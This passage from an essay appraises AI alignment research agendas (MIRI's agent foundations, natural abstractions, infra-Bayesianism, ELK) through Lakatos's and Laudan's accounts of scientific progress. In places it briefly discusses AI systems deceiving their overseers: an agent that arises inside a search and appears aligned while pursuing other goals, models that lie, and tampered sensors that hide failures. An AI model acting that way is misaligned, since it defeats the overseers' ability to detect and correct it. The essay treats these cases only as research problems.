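To state the fourth step exactly, let *Tᵢ* be the trader's trades on day *i*. Let *W* be any assignment of true and false to all statements that is consistent, by simple Boolean logic, with what the process has published by day *n*. The trader exploits the market if the values

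$$W(T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n),$$

taken over every *n* and every such *W*, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

If the price of some statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, making 20 cents each time without ever risking more than one share. The trader's gains would have no limit, so a logical inductor's prices must settle down.

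Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build a logical inductor. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders and combines them into one firm, admitting another trader each day. It caps each trader's losses at a budget of *b* dollars and gives trader number *k* with that budget a weight of 2^(−k−b), so that the infinite sum is finite. It then finds and posts prices at which the firm can make almost no money. The firm could exploit these prices if any one of its traders could, so its inability to do so means that no efficient trader can exploit them.

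They use this one criterion to prove formal versions of ten properties that people had wanted from a good reasoner. For example, if no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give about a 10% probability to the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7. It can also recognise that two possible outputs of a program exclude each other, even before it has the resources to run the program. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, notes that logical inductors come to trust their own reasoning strongly. This is relevant to Vingean reflection, although trusting one's own later beliefs is easier than trusting a different and smarter agent.

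Logical induction counts as progress by Laudan's measure, because it removed much of the conflict between the best theory of rational belief and the fact that reasoners have limited time. Lakatos's measure is harder to apply, because the theorem predicts no observation. The closest thing to extra content is that many separately proposed properties follow from one criterion. But people had already proposed those properties, so Lakatos would probably have given limited credit for deriving them.

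Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm wastes computing power, cannot direct its computation to chosen questions, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run. A better algorithm could not remove the last drawback entirely. Doing so would require a program that calculates, for every provable statement and every price below $1, a day after which the statement would always cost more than that. One could then find out whether any given statement is provable by searching both for a proof and for a price that the statement had failed to exceed after the calculated day. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below $1. Logicians have shown that no program can determine provability in general, so no program can calculate those days. Anyone relying on a logical inductor would therefore lack a general rule for how long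 to wait before trusting it.

### From six topics to embedded agency

In 2018, MIRI's researchers regrouped the problems in an illustrated series of posts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can see only on a screen and affect only through a controller, and he can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it, and she is made of the same kind of material, so the world can alter her.

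Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, describes agents like Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives a program of length *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, so none of these environments can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant feel that they understand Alexei, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

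They sort the open problems under four headings:

- Decision theory keeps its name from 2014.
- Embedded world-models covers the old topics of realistic world models and logical uncertainty.
- Robust delegation covers Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning, since in all three a weaker agent has to rely on a stronger one.
- Subsystem alignment is new. An agent that searches a large enough space of solutions may find one that is itself an agent with different goals, and that agent would have a reason to appear aligned.

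Their discussion of decision theory shows why more work was needed after logical induction. A robot can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. It looks for proofs about what each action would bring. If it proves that taking the $5 is better, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One statement it could try to prove is *P*, "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

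1. Suppose *P* is provable. The robot finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It therefore does not take the $10. A conditional with a false first half counts as true in logic, so *P* is true.
3. The robot can follow this argument, so it can prove that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true.
4. Löb's theorem states that whenever one can prove this about a statement, one can prove the statement itself. So *P* is provable, and given enough time to search, the robot takes the $5.

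The robot makes no logical mistake, but it lacks a sound way to reason about an action it will not take. Ordinary conditional probability has a similar fault. If the robot is certain it will not take the $10, the probability of any outcome given that action is undefined (0/0). A logical inductor gives better probabilities but provides no account of what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant also still list logical uncertainty as an open problem.

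*Embedded Agency* mostly changes how the agenda is presented. It keeps the same method, and three of its four headings contain problems from 2014. Subsystem alignment adds a claim about the world, that dangerous agents may arise by accident inside a search their designers thought they understood. This fits the old core well because it gives another reason to distrust systems that only perform well in tests.

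### What MIRI announced

MIRI had already begun other work. In 2016, Taylor applied two of the six topics, error tolerance and value specification (the later name for value learning), to machine learning systems in eight research areas.

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it had also been pursuing new research directions since 2017 and would keep most of the results private by default. One direction was a search for new foundations for optimisation that would be understandable from the start and could replace gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. MIRI said at the time that its work on agent foundations would continue.

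At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the push begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The report was about MIRI's undisclosed work, though people sometimes quote it as an admission that agent foundations failed. Public work continued, and Garrabrant published a new mathematical treatment of causal structure the following year. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of the undisclosed work, so it should count for little for or against the agenda.

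In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a popular book arguing for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

This last change follows from the agenda's commitments. If an AI system built without theory is unlikely to be aligned, and the theory will not be ready, then it is sensible to stop people from building the system. In Laudan's terms, MIRI seems to have stopped pursuing the agenda while still accepting its central claim.

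### Wentworth's natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, started by asking how an agent can have a useful model of a world much larger than itself. In 2019 he presented his work on abstraction as a way to approach the problems of embedded agency. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, because the world makes some summaries far more useful than others.

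By the end of 2023 he and David Lorell had a precise version of this for simple cases. Let *X₁* and *X₂* be two distant parts of a system, such as two regions of a gas at equilibrium. A summary *Λ* is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know *Λ*, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other, so that $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
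- Redundancy: you can work out *Λ* from *X₁* alone, and also from *X₂* alone.

The temperature of the gas approximately meets both conditions. If another agent uses a different summary, *M*, that also meets the mediation condition, then the two parts are independent given *M*, and each part alone still determines *Λ*. Two independent parts can each determine the same quantity only if that quantity is constant, so *Λ* is fixed once *M* is known. If *M* is also a natural latent, the same argument shows that *Λ* determines *M*, so the two agents' summaries carry the same information.

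The result requires the two agents to agree about the probabilities of what they observe, and it does not show that the concepts people care about are natural latents. If they are, the result would help solve ontology identification, because an agent that adopted a new theory of physics would still have something in its model that corresponded to "diamond".

Wentworth keeps the agenda's view that researchers must clear up basic confusions about agents before they can align a powerful one, and its requirement that the theory apply to minds in general. He drops the plan to design the agent from that theory, because he expects to find natural abstractions inside systems that training or evolution has produced. He adopts the problem of embeddedness and two of the 2014 questions about world models, but makes little use of logical induction.

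### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who worked with MIRI's support, published a separate agenda in 2018 and a status report on it in 2023. She wants a theory of agents built on learning theory, the branch of mathematics that proves how well a system can learn from limited data. Its basic measure is regret:

$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward of the best policy}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{reward of the agent}]$$

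An agent has learned an environment if its average regret shrinks towards zero over time. The usual proofs assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers, which Emmy's cannot be. Kosoy and her collaborator Alex Appel therefore developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a whole set *K* of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent picks the policy *π* whose worst result within the set is best:

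$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in K}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U]$$

Suppose that every second digit in a sequence is 0, and that the others follow a rule too complicated for an agent to model. The agent's hypothesis can specify the zeros and leave the other digits open. The agent can then learn to bet correctly on the zeros without a true model of the whole sequence.

Kosoy and Appel extended the approach in 2021 to agents that have no fixed boundary with their environment, and offered it as a theory of naturalised induction, the first of the fourteen problems. The 2023 report builds on this to propose an alignment scheme in which an AI system infers which computations the physical world is running, finds the user among them and works out what the user wants. The scheme depends on unproved conjectures.

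Kosoy keeps nearly all the 2014 commitments, including the plan to design an aligned agent from theory. She replaces the earlier formal tools, which relied heavily on proofs about proofs. This is a modest change, because Soares and Fallenstein had called formal logic only "a good starting point". She does not build on logical induction either, and had worked on her own approach to logical uncertainty at about the same time.

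Others also still work on the original problems. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most obvious way to put AIXI inside its world, letting it predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its observations. Researchers had usually assumed that this fails, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail. Because the agent chooses its own actions, it is hard to guarantee that it will learn to predict them.

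### Did the tradition end when MIRI left?

An organisation can leave an agenda for reasons that have little to do with the agenda's merits, such as money, staff or a deadline. Abandoning a programme means giving up its core, and a tradition ends when nobody builds on its problems and results any longer. In 2024 an organisation clearly left the agent foundations agenda, but it is not clear that the programme was abandoned or that the tradition ended.

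MIRI's strategy always differed from the agenda. Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory the agenda cites, recalls that around 2013 MIRI planned to build a self-improving, friendly AI itself with a small team. Others doubt that it still had this plan in 2016. Either way, researchers could work on counterfactuals or logical uncertainty without sharing the plan.

Whether a programme ended depends on what was in its core. The core certainly included the demand that theory come first. Deep learning produced very capable systems without such a theory, and defenders of the demand usually protect it by denying that evidence from these systems bears on the question, which is an example of Lakatos's negative heuristic. One of them recently argued that nobody can do empirical work on superintelligence before it exists.

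The plan to design an agent from theory was probably in MIRI's core too. When deep learning became dominant, MIRI looked for a replacement for gradient descent instead of adapting its theory to the systems that gradient descent produces. On this reading, Lakatos's rule implies that Kosoy is continuing the 2014 programme with a new protective belt, while Wentworth has started a different programme.

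On Laudan's account, both belong to one tradition that has branched. Each addresses difficulties that the 2014 agenda listed as unsolved and keeps most of its commitments. The evidence for continuity is weakest in the use of earlier results, because both researchers took over MIRI's questions but made little use of its mathematics, even its best theorem. If natural latents succeed, that would therefore vindicate MIRI's choice of problems more than its work on them. The tradition can't be traced through people either, since the 2014 agenda discusses Christiano's proposal for assigning prior probabilities to logical sentences, and he went on to found a rival agenda.

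### A decade without a usable theory

MIRI's departure is evidence that the agenda was too slow. The people who knew it best concluded that it would not deliver in time, and a funder should take that seriously. The departure is not evidence that theory is unnecessary or that the problems are badly posed. Anyone who reads it as a refutation has to explain why MIRI now argues for a halt instead of joining the researchers who think existing methods are sufficient.

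The agenda's record is a stronger argument against it. A speaker who surveyed the field for a university audience in Tokyo described it as a set of research programmes that were still rooted in the idealised agents of 2014 and had not caught up with deep learning. If the mathematics applies to any agent, researchers should be able to ask whether a language model updates its beliefs like a logical inductor, or which decision theory it follows, but the speaker found hardly any work that tried. A paper on cooperation between programs credits its main result to a researcher who now calls agent foundations an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems under development.

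Another critic compares agent foundations to the work of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who dressed his theories in algebraic notation. The critic's example is Andrew Critch's work on boundaries, which begins with an employee who keeps work separate from private life and later defines a boundary by a technical condition on probabilities. The critic thinks this adds precision to an inherently approximate idea, and that researchers then build further abstractions on it.

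Readers of the essay replied that the critic accuses the field of both too little rigour and too much. They are right that these charges are in tension, and the comparison does not fit logical induction, which has explicit definitions and theorems that anyone can check. But a theorem can be rigorous without describing anything that anyone will build. The critic's better point is that the field seldom tests how its abstractions relate to real systems.

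Ngo takes the other side in his 2026 retrospective on alignment. He says the field once treated alignment as a hard scientific problem but now mostly improves existing systems step by step. He thinks agent foundations is the only part of the field that still consistently looks for deep new concepts. He now works on it himself, after being fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety. He answers the complaint that intelligence is too messy for a theory like those in physics by arguing that motion looked just as messy before Newton, and life before Darwin. This is a reason to try, but he admits that some subjects have stayed messy.

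He and others also point out that few people have tried. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017, when it also gave $30 million to OpenAI and almost $10 million to university groups. One of its staff justified this partly by the lack of support for agent foundations among AI researchers, most of whom did not yet take the risk seriously. Scarce money helps to explain why progress was slow, but it was still slow, and theoretical work needs less money than most research.

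Lakatos set no time limit, so ten years alone cannot make a programme degenerate. One could also call agent foundations stagnant in Branahl's sense, if its obstacle is the absence of superintelligent systems to study. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand both the abstract problem and why a practical system should be expected to solve it, and they postponed the second until practical smarter-than-human systems existed. That excuse has become weaker, because today's systems are close enough to start on the second. A fair test, based on the chess analogy, is whether the theory helps anyone see what a trained network's shortcuts approximate, and so far it has not.

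The natural abstractions hypothesis has the best chance of passing Lakatos's test of predicting new facts. It implies that separately trained networks should develop matching internal concepts, which researchers can check. Interpretability researchers had reported some matching features before Wentworth proposed the hypothesis, so by Lakatos's standard those findings lend it little support. It would gain more if Wentworth used the conditions for a natural latent to predict correctly, before anyone looked, which concepts two networks would share and which they would not.

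## How the choice of unit changes the verdict on an agenda

Prosaic alignment, ELK and agent foundations have all branched, so any estimate of their progress depends on which pieces of work the appraiser counts together. An invented example shows how much this choice can matter even when two appraisers agree about everything else.

### One record divided two ways

Suppose an agenda aims to detect when AI systems lie. For two periods, its researchers assume that each model has a single internal signal of dishonesty, which one detector can learn to detect. They then give up this core commitment and assume that models lie in several ways, each needing its own detector. The table gives invented weights for the problems the agenda has solved, its anomalies (problems that a rival has solved but the agenda has not) and its conceptual problems. Effectiveness is the first weight minus the other two,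 as in Laudan's formula.

| Period | Core | Solved | Anomalies | Conceptual | Effectiveness | With anomalies doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One signal | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | One signal | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Several kinds of lie | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Several kinds of lie | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Appraised as one research tradition, the agenda gained 5 in effectiveness, rising from −1 to 4. Lakatos's rule divides it into two programmes because its core changed. The first rose from −1 to 0 and the second from 3 to 4, a gain of 1 each. The jump of 3 between them, which is most of the improvement, counts towards neither programme's gain.

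It is fairer to count the jump as a reason to prefer the second programme to the first than as progress by the second. Starting the second programme's score from zero would include the jump and give a gain of 4, but it would also credit the programme with everything it could solve on its first day, including solutions taken over from its predecessor. The jump helps someone decide which assumption to work with, but it is poor evidence of how fast the second programme is improving.

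The verdict also depends on the weights, for which Laudan had no precise criteria. If anomalies count double, the scores become −1, −1, 1 and 1. The tradition has still gained 2, but the whole gain came with the change of core, and the agenda has made no progress since. If anomalies count 2.5 times as much, the scores are −1, −1.5, 0 and −0.5, so the tradition has gained 0.5 although each programme has lost 0.5. Two appraisers who agree on every problem and every weight could therefore report opposite trends if one appraises the tradition and the other appraises the programmes.

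### What a test of novel predictions would add

Lakatos would not have used these scores, since the example borrows only his rule for counting programmes. His own test is whether each new version of a theory predicts something unexpected and whether experiments confirm at least some of those predictions, and the table doesn't include the information needed to apply it.

Suppose the researchers dropped the single signal because their detector kept failing on certain models, and then built new detectors to fit those models. By Laudan's measure, they would have solved more problems. Lakatos would give them no credit, because they knew all the facts before they changed the theory.

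Suppose the new core implied that a detector trained on lies about facts would miss lies about a model's own plans, while the old core implied that one detector should catch both. If experimenters confirmed the new core's prediction, Lakatos would count it as a new fact. The second programme would have a good claim to have superseded the first, provided it could also explain why a single detector had worked as well as it did.

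His test could also reverse the verdict on the step from period three to period four. With anomalies doubled, effectiveness stays at 1, but one surprising and successful prediction in that time could make the programme progressive. The disappearance of the conceptual problem in period three would not count on his test unless it led to a prediction.

An appraiser can use both tests by marking which solved problems the researchers had predicted. In alignment, the predicted ones deserve extra weight because researchers want to know how systems will behave in situations that nobody has tried.

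### Growth that hides failure, and revision that looks like death

An appraiser who uses traditions as the unit can end up treating every failure as growth. Each time a detector fails, the group can report that it has learned something, revise a commitment and keep all its earlier successes in the total. With prosaic alignment, for example, the appraiser could count the success of InstructGPT in favour of the older search for a method that would scale, even though InstructGPT contributed little to that search.

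Someone who uses programmes runs the opposite risk, because even a sensible revision of the core ends the programme. Researchers who revise a core assumption after an experiment shows it was false lose their record, while colleagues who ignore the experiment keep theirs. If funders judge agendas this way, researchers have a reason to hide their revisions, or to describe their core so vaguely that nothing could contradict it. A group with many failures also has a reason to announce a new core, because a new programme starts with no failures.

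Four precautions would reduce both risks:

- Date the commitments. At the start of a grant, the group writes down its commitments of aim, world and method, and what result would lead it to give up each one. If that result arrives and the group revises the commitment, it has done what it said it would. Founders of a young agenda may not yet know what their core is, so they should be free to change the list as long as the old versions stay public.
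- Record dropped problems as losses. Suppose that in period four the group declares its anomalies, with a weight of 3, to be outside its scope. Its effectiveness rises from 4 to 7, although nobody has solved anything. Unsolved problems that no rival has solved are not in the formula at all, so a group can drop them without any effect on its score. Both kinds should stay on the list until someone shows that the problem rested on a mistake or no longer matters.
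- List gains and losses separately when the core changes. The solved weight in the example rises from 4 to 7. The new detectors may solve all the old problems and others with a weight of 3, or they may fail on old problems with a weight of 2 and solve new ones with a weight of 5. The score is the same, but in the second case anyone relying on the old detector has lost something.
- Report the total for the tradition, the total for each programme and the jump between them. If all of these point the same way, nobody needs to settle whether the agenda is still the same one.

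These precautions work better if someone outside the group decides where the core changed before seeing the scores, because a person who already knows the scores can choose whichever unit gives the answer they prefer.

### Replacing a hard problem with an easier one

Some groups keep the name of their problem but work on an easier one, which is often reasonable. Newton first modelled planets as points, but he had a plan for making the model more realistic. Substituting an easier problem does harm when a group has no such plan and still presents its results as progress on the original problem.

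In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth argues that the field systematically favours such substitutions. In his story of the two newcomers, Alice leaves ELK or loses her funding, while Bob's tangible results on an easier problem keep him funded. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress, but they can hardly measure how much his work matters for human survival. If this happens across the field, most researchers end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are important. Wentworth calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight.

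AI companies may select ideas in a similar way. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build AGI and needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two thinkers, one whose views rule out racing and one whose views could, if read loosely, permit it. He adopts the second thinker's views, and the version that spreads through the company is even more favourable to racing.

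Wentworth also thinks that individuals turn away from hard problems. His third newcomer, Carol, realises that tampering with sensors could make some failures undetectable, and wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without relying on accurate sensors. She can't see where to start, so she goes back to something easier. She justifies this only afterwards, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem. As a remedy, Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics PhD and letting them form a community largely separate from the present field.

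He offers little evidence for any of this. He assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and refers readers to other posts for the arguments. He also concedes that, on his model, the easy problems could be the right ones. Selection can therefore explain why a kind of work spreads, but it doesn't show whether the work is useful.

The researcher Leo Gao replied that most work in any field is poor, but a few people do good work anyway. He compared prosaic alignment to neural networks, which many language and vision researchers once dismissed as shallow pattern-matchers that had nothing to do with real understanding. The networks did have serious weaknesses, but people who scaled them up were still making progress on intelligence. Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is poor, but said that in alignment the most influential work is poor too. Gao answered that the most popular work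 in AI was also, for a long time, not the most important. For example, many academics disliked GPT-2.

Gao's history is a good reason not to dismiss work merely because it approaches the hard problem indirectly. It does not show that any particular alignment method is like neural networks rather than the many approaches that led nowhere. Gao said that, at the time of GPT-2, it was unclear whether such models were a step towards general intelligence. Gao and Wentworth both thought interpretability might eventually work, but Wentworth said the field would need about ten times as long as it seems to have.

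One reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation, because people should work where they can make progress. Another critic denied that Alice could know she was making no progress, since worst-case objections do not rule out an imperfect combination of methods that works in practice. A third said that theorists may be streetlighting too, because they can produce elegant mathematics about toy models without any sign that it applies to real systems.

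In a reply to Wentworth's follow-up, *so you want to make marginal progress*, Greenblatt questioned whether every field has a central problem. AI systems improve through better data, architectures and hardware, and researchers can work on most of these separately and combine the results. He thinks medicine and computer chess are similar. Wentworth answered that people in such fields have already solved the central problem. Greenblatt pointed out that many people did not notice when this happened in deep learning, so alignment researchers might not notice either. A mechanical engineer added that the hard part of designing something like a surgical robot is usually working out the requirements, since the best design is useless if those are wrong.

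Much of this dispute is about how to weight problems. Bob's modest results deserve some weight if Greenblatt is right that they add up, and almost none if Wentworth is right. An appraiser has to make this judgement whether the unit is a tradition or a programme, so switching units will not correct for problem substitution. Wentworth suggested a more useful check, which is to ask whether a result would still matter after researchers had solved the rest of the problem and, in doing so, changed several other things in unforeseen ways.

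### Changes that come from outside

Lakatos and Laudan both explain changes in research mainly by reasons within science. But an alignment group may change its agenda because a grant has ended, a company is hiring or a new model has become available.

Participants in the debate over Wentworth's post described several such pressures. One recalled people openly saying that the real problems were too hard and that, since they needed to eat and have friends, they would work on something else vaguely related to safety. Another thought that AI companies select good engineers, who can make quick progress on well-defined tasks but don't need to spend much time choosing a direction. A researcher whom MIRI had once supported said that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach like agent foundations was doomed. If so, the agenda lost potential recruits even though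 nobody had shown that its problems couldn't be solved.

Such a change is hard to appraise because its cause and its justification can differ. A group that moves to a fashionable topic for the money may still choose a better problem. The identity questions help a little, since an earlier paper may have listed the difficulty that the change addresses. But most agendas have so many recognised difficulties that a group can find one to justify almost any move.

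New models are the hardest case because a more capable model may both refute one of an agenda's commitments about the world and make a previously impossible experiment easy. Researchers who start using the model could be responding to the evidence, the convenience or both, and may not know which.

It would help if groups recorded the external circumstances of each change, such as the end of a grant, alongside the scientific reasons they give. An appraiser should still judge the new work on its results, whatever prompted the change, but the cause helps predict what the group will do next. If the group changed direction to get funding, a funder should expect it to do so again when funding priorities change.

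### Counting solutions for systems that do not exist

A solution, in Laudan's sense, to the central problems of alignment has to describe the behaviour of AI systems that nobody has built. Researchers can show that a detector catches lies in current models, but nobody can yet check whether it would catch them in a much more capable system.

With the invented scores, the verdict depends heavily on that claim. Suppose the appraiser thinks only half of the solved weight will carry over to future systems, but all of the rival's solutions will. The solved weights become 1, 2, 3.5 and 4.5, and the effectiveness scores become −2, −2, −0.5 and −0.5, so the agenda has again made no progress since its core changed. If the rival's solutions are equally doubtful, the anomalies should also be halved. The effectiveness scores are then −2, −1.5, 0.5 and 1, and the agenda has progressed since the change.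 An appraiser who discounts one agenda for relying on present-day models therefore has to apply the same standard to its rivals.

Designers of commercial aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Navaie mentions this target but does not recommend a similar numerical standard for alignment, because the field has no accident statistics, no settled list of ways to fail and no stable system to measure. A capable AI system can also receive an effectively unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests could show how often it fails.

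Greenblatt and Wentworth disagree about how much present work will carry over. Greenblatt thinks that using current methods carefully and laboriously could reduce the risk of handing control to a superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and that he might be persuaded the figure is considerably lower. Wentworth finds this hard to imagine. He doubts that far superhuman systems would still be neural networks that use human language internally, and he can't think of a current technique that would plausibly work on them. Greenblatt replies that developers could choose to keep using machine learning so that their safety methods still applied, even if another approach were more competitive. So the value of a solved problem may depend on what companies decide to build, as well as on how AI works.

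One partial remedy is to list problems solved in existing systems separately from arguments that the solutions will last, so that a large number of problems solved in current models does not hide the lack of an argument about future ones. Preference training would have a strong entry in the first list and a weak one in the second. Iterated amplification would have little in the first and a disputed argument in the second.

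### A code of norms for alignment research

Navaie's 2026 proposal is the most detailed attempt to make alignment researchers keep better records. It sets out eight principles for research papers, including registering hypotheses before an experiment, reporting failures as well as successes, and getting at least one outside team to try to break any major safety claim. Researchers would also keep an "uncertainty register" of their assumptions, the ways they could be wrong, and the evidence that would show it.

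The duties increase with the stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work only have to label conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a light version of the register. Anyone using an experiment to steer a research agenda needs a registered plan, full reporting and materials for replication. A company that uses a claim to justify deploying a system has to meet all eight principles, apart from documented exceptions for dangerous information.

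Preregistration would help with Lakatos's test because it records when a prediction was made. If the researchers in the invented example had registered the claim that their old detector would miss lies about plans, nobody could later accuse them of fitting the theory to the result. But a cautious group could register only what everyone already expects, so an appraiser would still have to check what rival views implied to judge whether a prediction was novel.

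The proposal is less effective against drift because it applies mainly to individual papers. A group can register every experiment, report every result honestly and still move to an easier problem between one paper and the next. The simplest improvement would be an uncertainty register for the whole agenda, which would serve as the dated list of commitments. This matters most for theoretical work such as agent foundations, to which Navaie's lightest duties would usually apply. Keeping those duties light is reasonable, since heavy paperwork could discourage people from trying new ideas.

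It is also unclear how well the code would work. Navaie used it to score eight influential papers, including the 2017 paper on preference training and the one on InstructGPT. All eight scored zero out of two for full reporting and for uncertainty accounting. Navaie claims that independent verification scored close to zero as well, but the paper's averages are between 0.75 and 1 for three of the four kinds of research. A score of 1 can mean that the researchers checked their work well but no outsiders did, so independent verification may still be lacking even though Navaie describes the scores wrongly. Navaie did most of the scoring, and a second person scored three of the papers and agreed on 83% of the individual scores. As Navaie acknowledges, the exercise shows that people can apply the code, not that papers with higher scores contain better or safer research.

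Adoption is also difficult, because a company that is the only one to accept hostile replication takes on burdens that its competitors avoid. Navaie suggests that conferences, funders and regulators require the practices, and that funders spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on competitive grants to refute prominent claims. To prevent researchers from merely filling in forms, a lottery would select some claims for independent checking. The grants are the most promising part of the proposal, because one funder can start them without waiting for the rest of the field. They would also pay people to search for failures that a group has little reason to look for in its own work.

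### Choosing work without accepting it

Laudan's distinction between acceptance and pursuit allows a funder to support the lie-detection agenda without believing that its detectors will work on superhuman systems. The funder still needs to know how fast the agenda is progressing, and the choice of unit can change that judgment enough to decide who gets the money.

Suppose a rival agenda has gained 1.5 per step. If the lie-detection agenda is one tradition, it gained 5 over three steps, or about 1.7 per step, and a funder who follows the fastest tradition would choose it. But it has gained only 1 per step since its core changed, so a funder who judges by programme would choose the rival.

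The better figure depends on what the grant is for. If it supports the present method, the rate since the core changed is more relevant, because the jump happened when researchers replaced the old method. If it supports a team that is free to change direction, the jump should count too, as evidence that the team revises its assumptions well. But one good revision is weak evidence, and a funder should check whether the people who made it are still on the team.

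A single step is also very little to base a rate on. Funders can learn more by agreeing in advance on what the next grant should produce, and on at least one result that would count against the agenda. The Alignment Research Center's plan has this advantage, since Christiano thinks its failure could well become apparent within a year.

A funder also needs a reason to support slower agendas. *A Quest for Knowledge* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show that research on unusually novel questions can bring benefits later, as other researchers fill the gap between the new result and existing knowledge, even when a less novel question would bring a larger immediate benefit. The model supports keeping some money for ambitious work like agent foundations, but it does not justify funding the most novel idea, because the benefits of a discovery do not keep rising with its novelty. Nor can a funder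 use the model to tell whether anyone will eventually solve a hard problem.

A researcher choosing a project faces a similar decision but has only one career. Someone who sees a way to start on a neglected problem has a better reason to pursue it than a funder looking at the agenda's average record. Someone like Alice, who sees no way forward after several months, can reasonably leave without concluding that the problem is unimportant or insoluble. She should publish what she tried and why it failed, and funders should pay for the time this takes. Otherwise the next person to take up ELK may spend months learning the same thing, and appraisers will see only Bob's results.

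Deciding to pursue an agenda also doesn't justify relying on it. A funder might pay for work on lie detectors because they are improving quickly, but a company that wants to rely on those detectors to deploy a model needs evidence about that model, which neither the tradition's long record nor the programme's recent gains can provide. That evidence must come from the kind of severe, independent test that Navaie's code requires for any major safety claim. If nobody can yet run such a test, the agenda's promise justifies continuing the research but not deploying the model.
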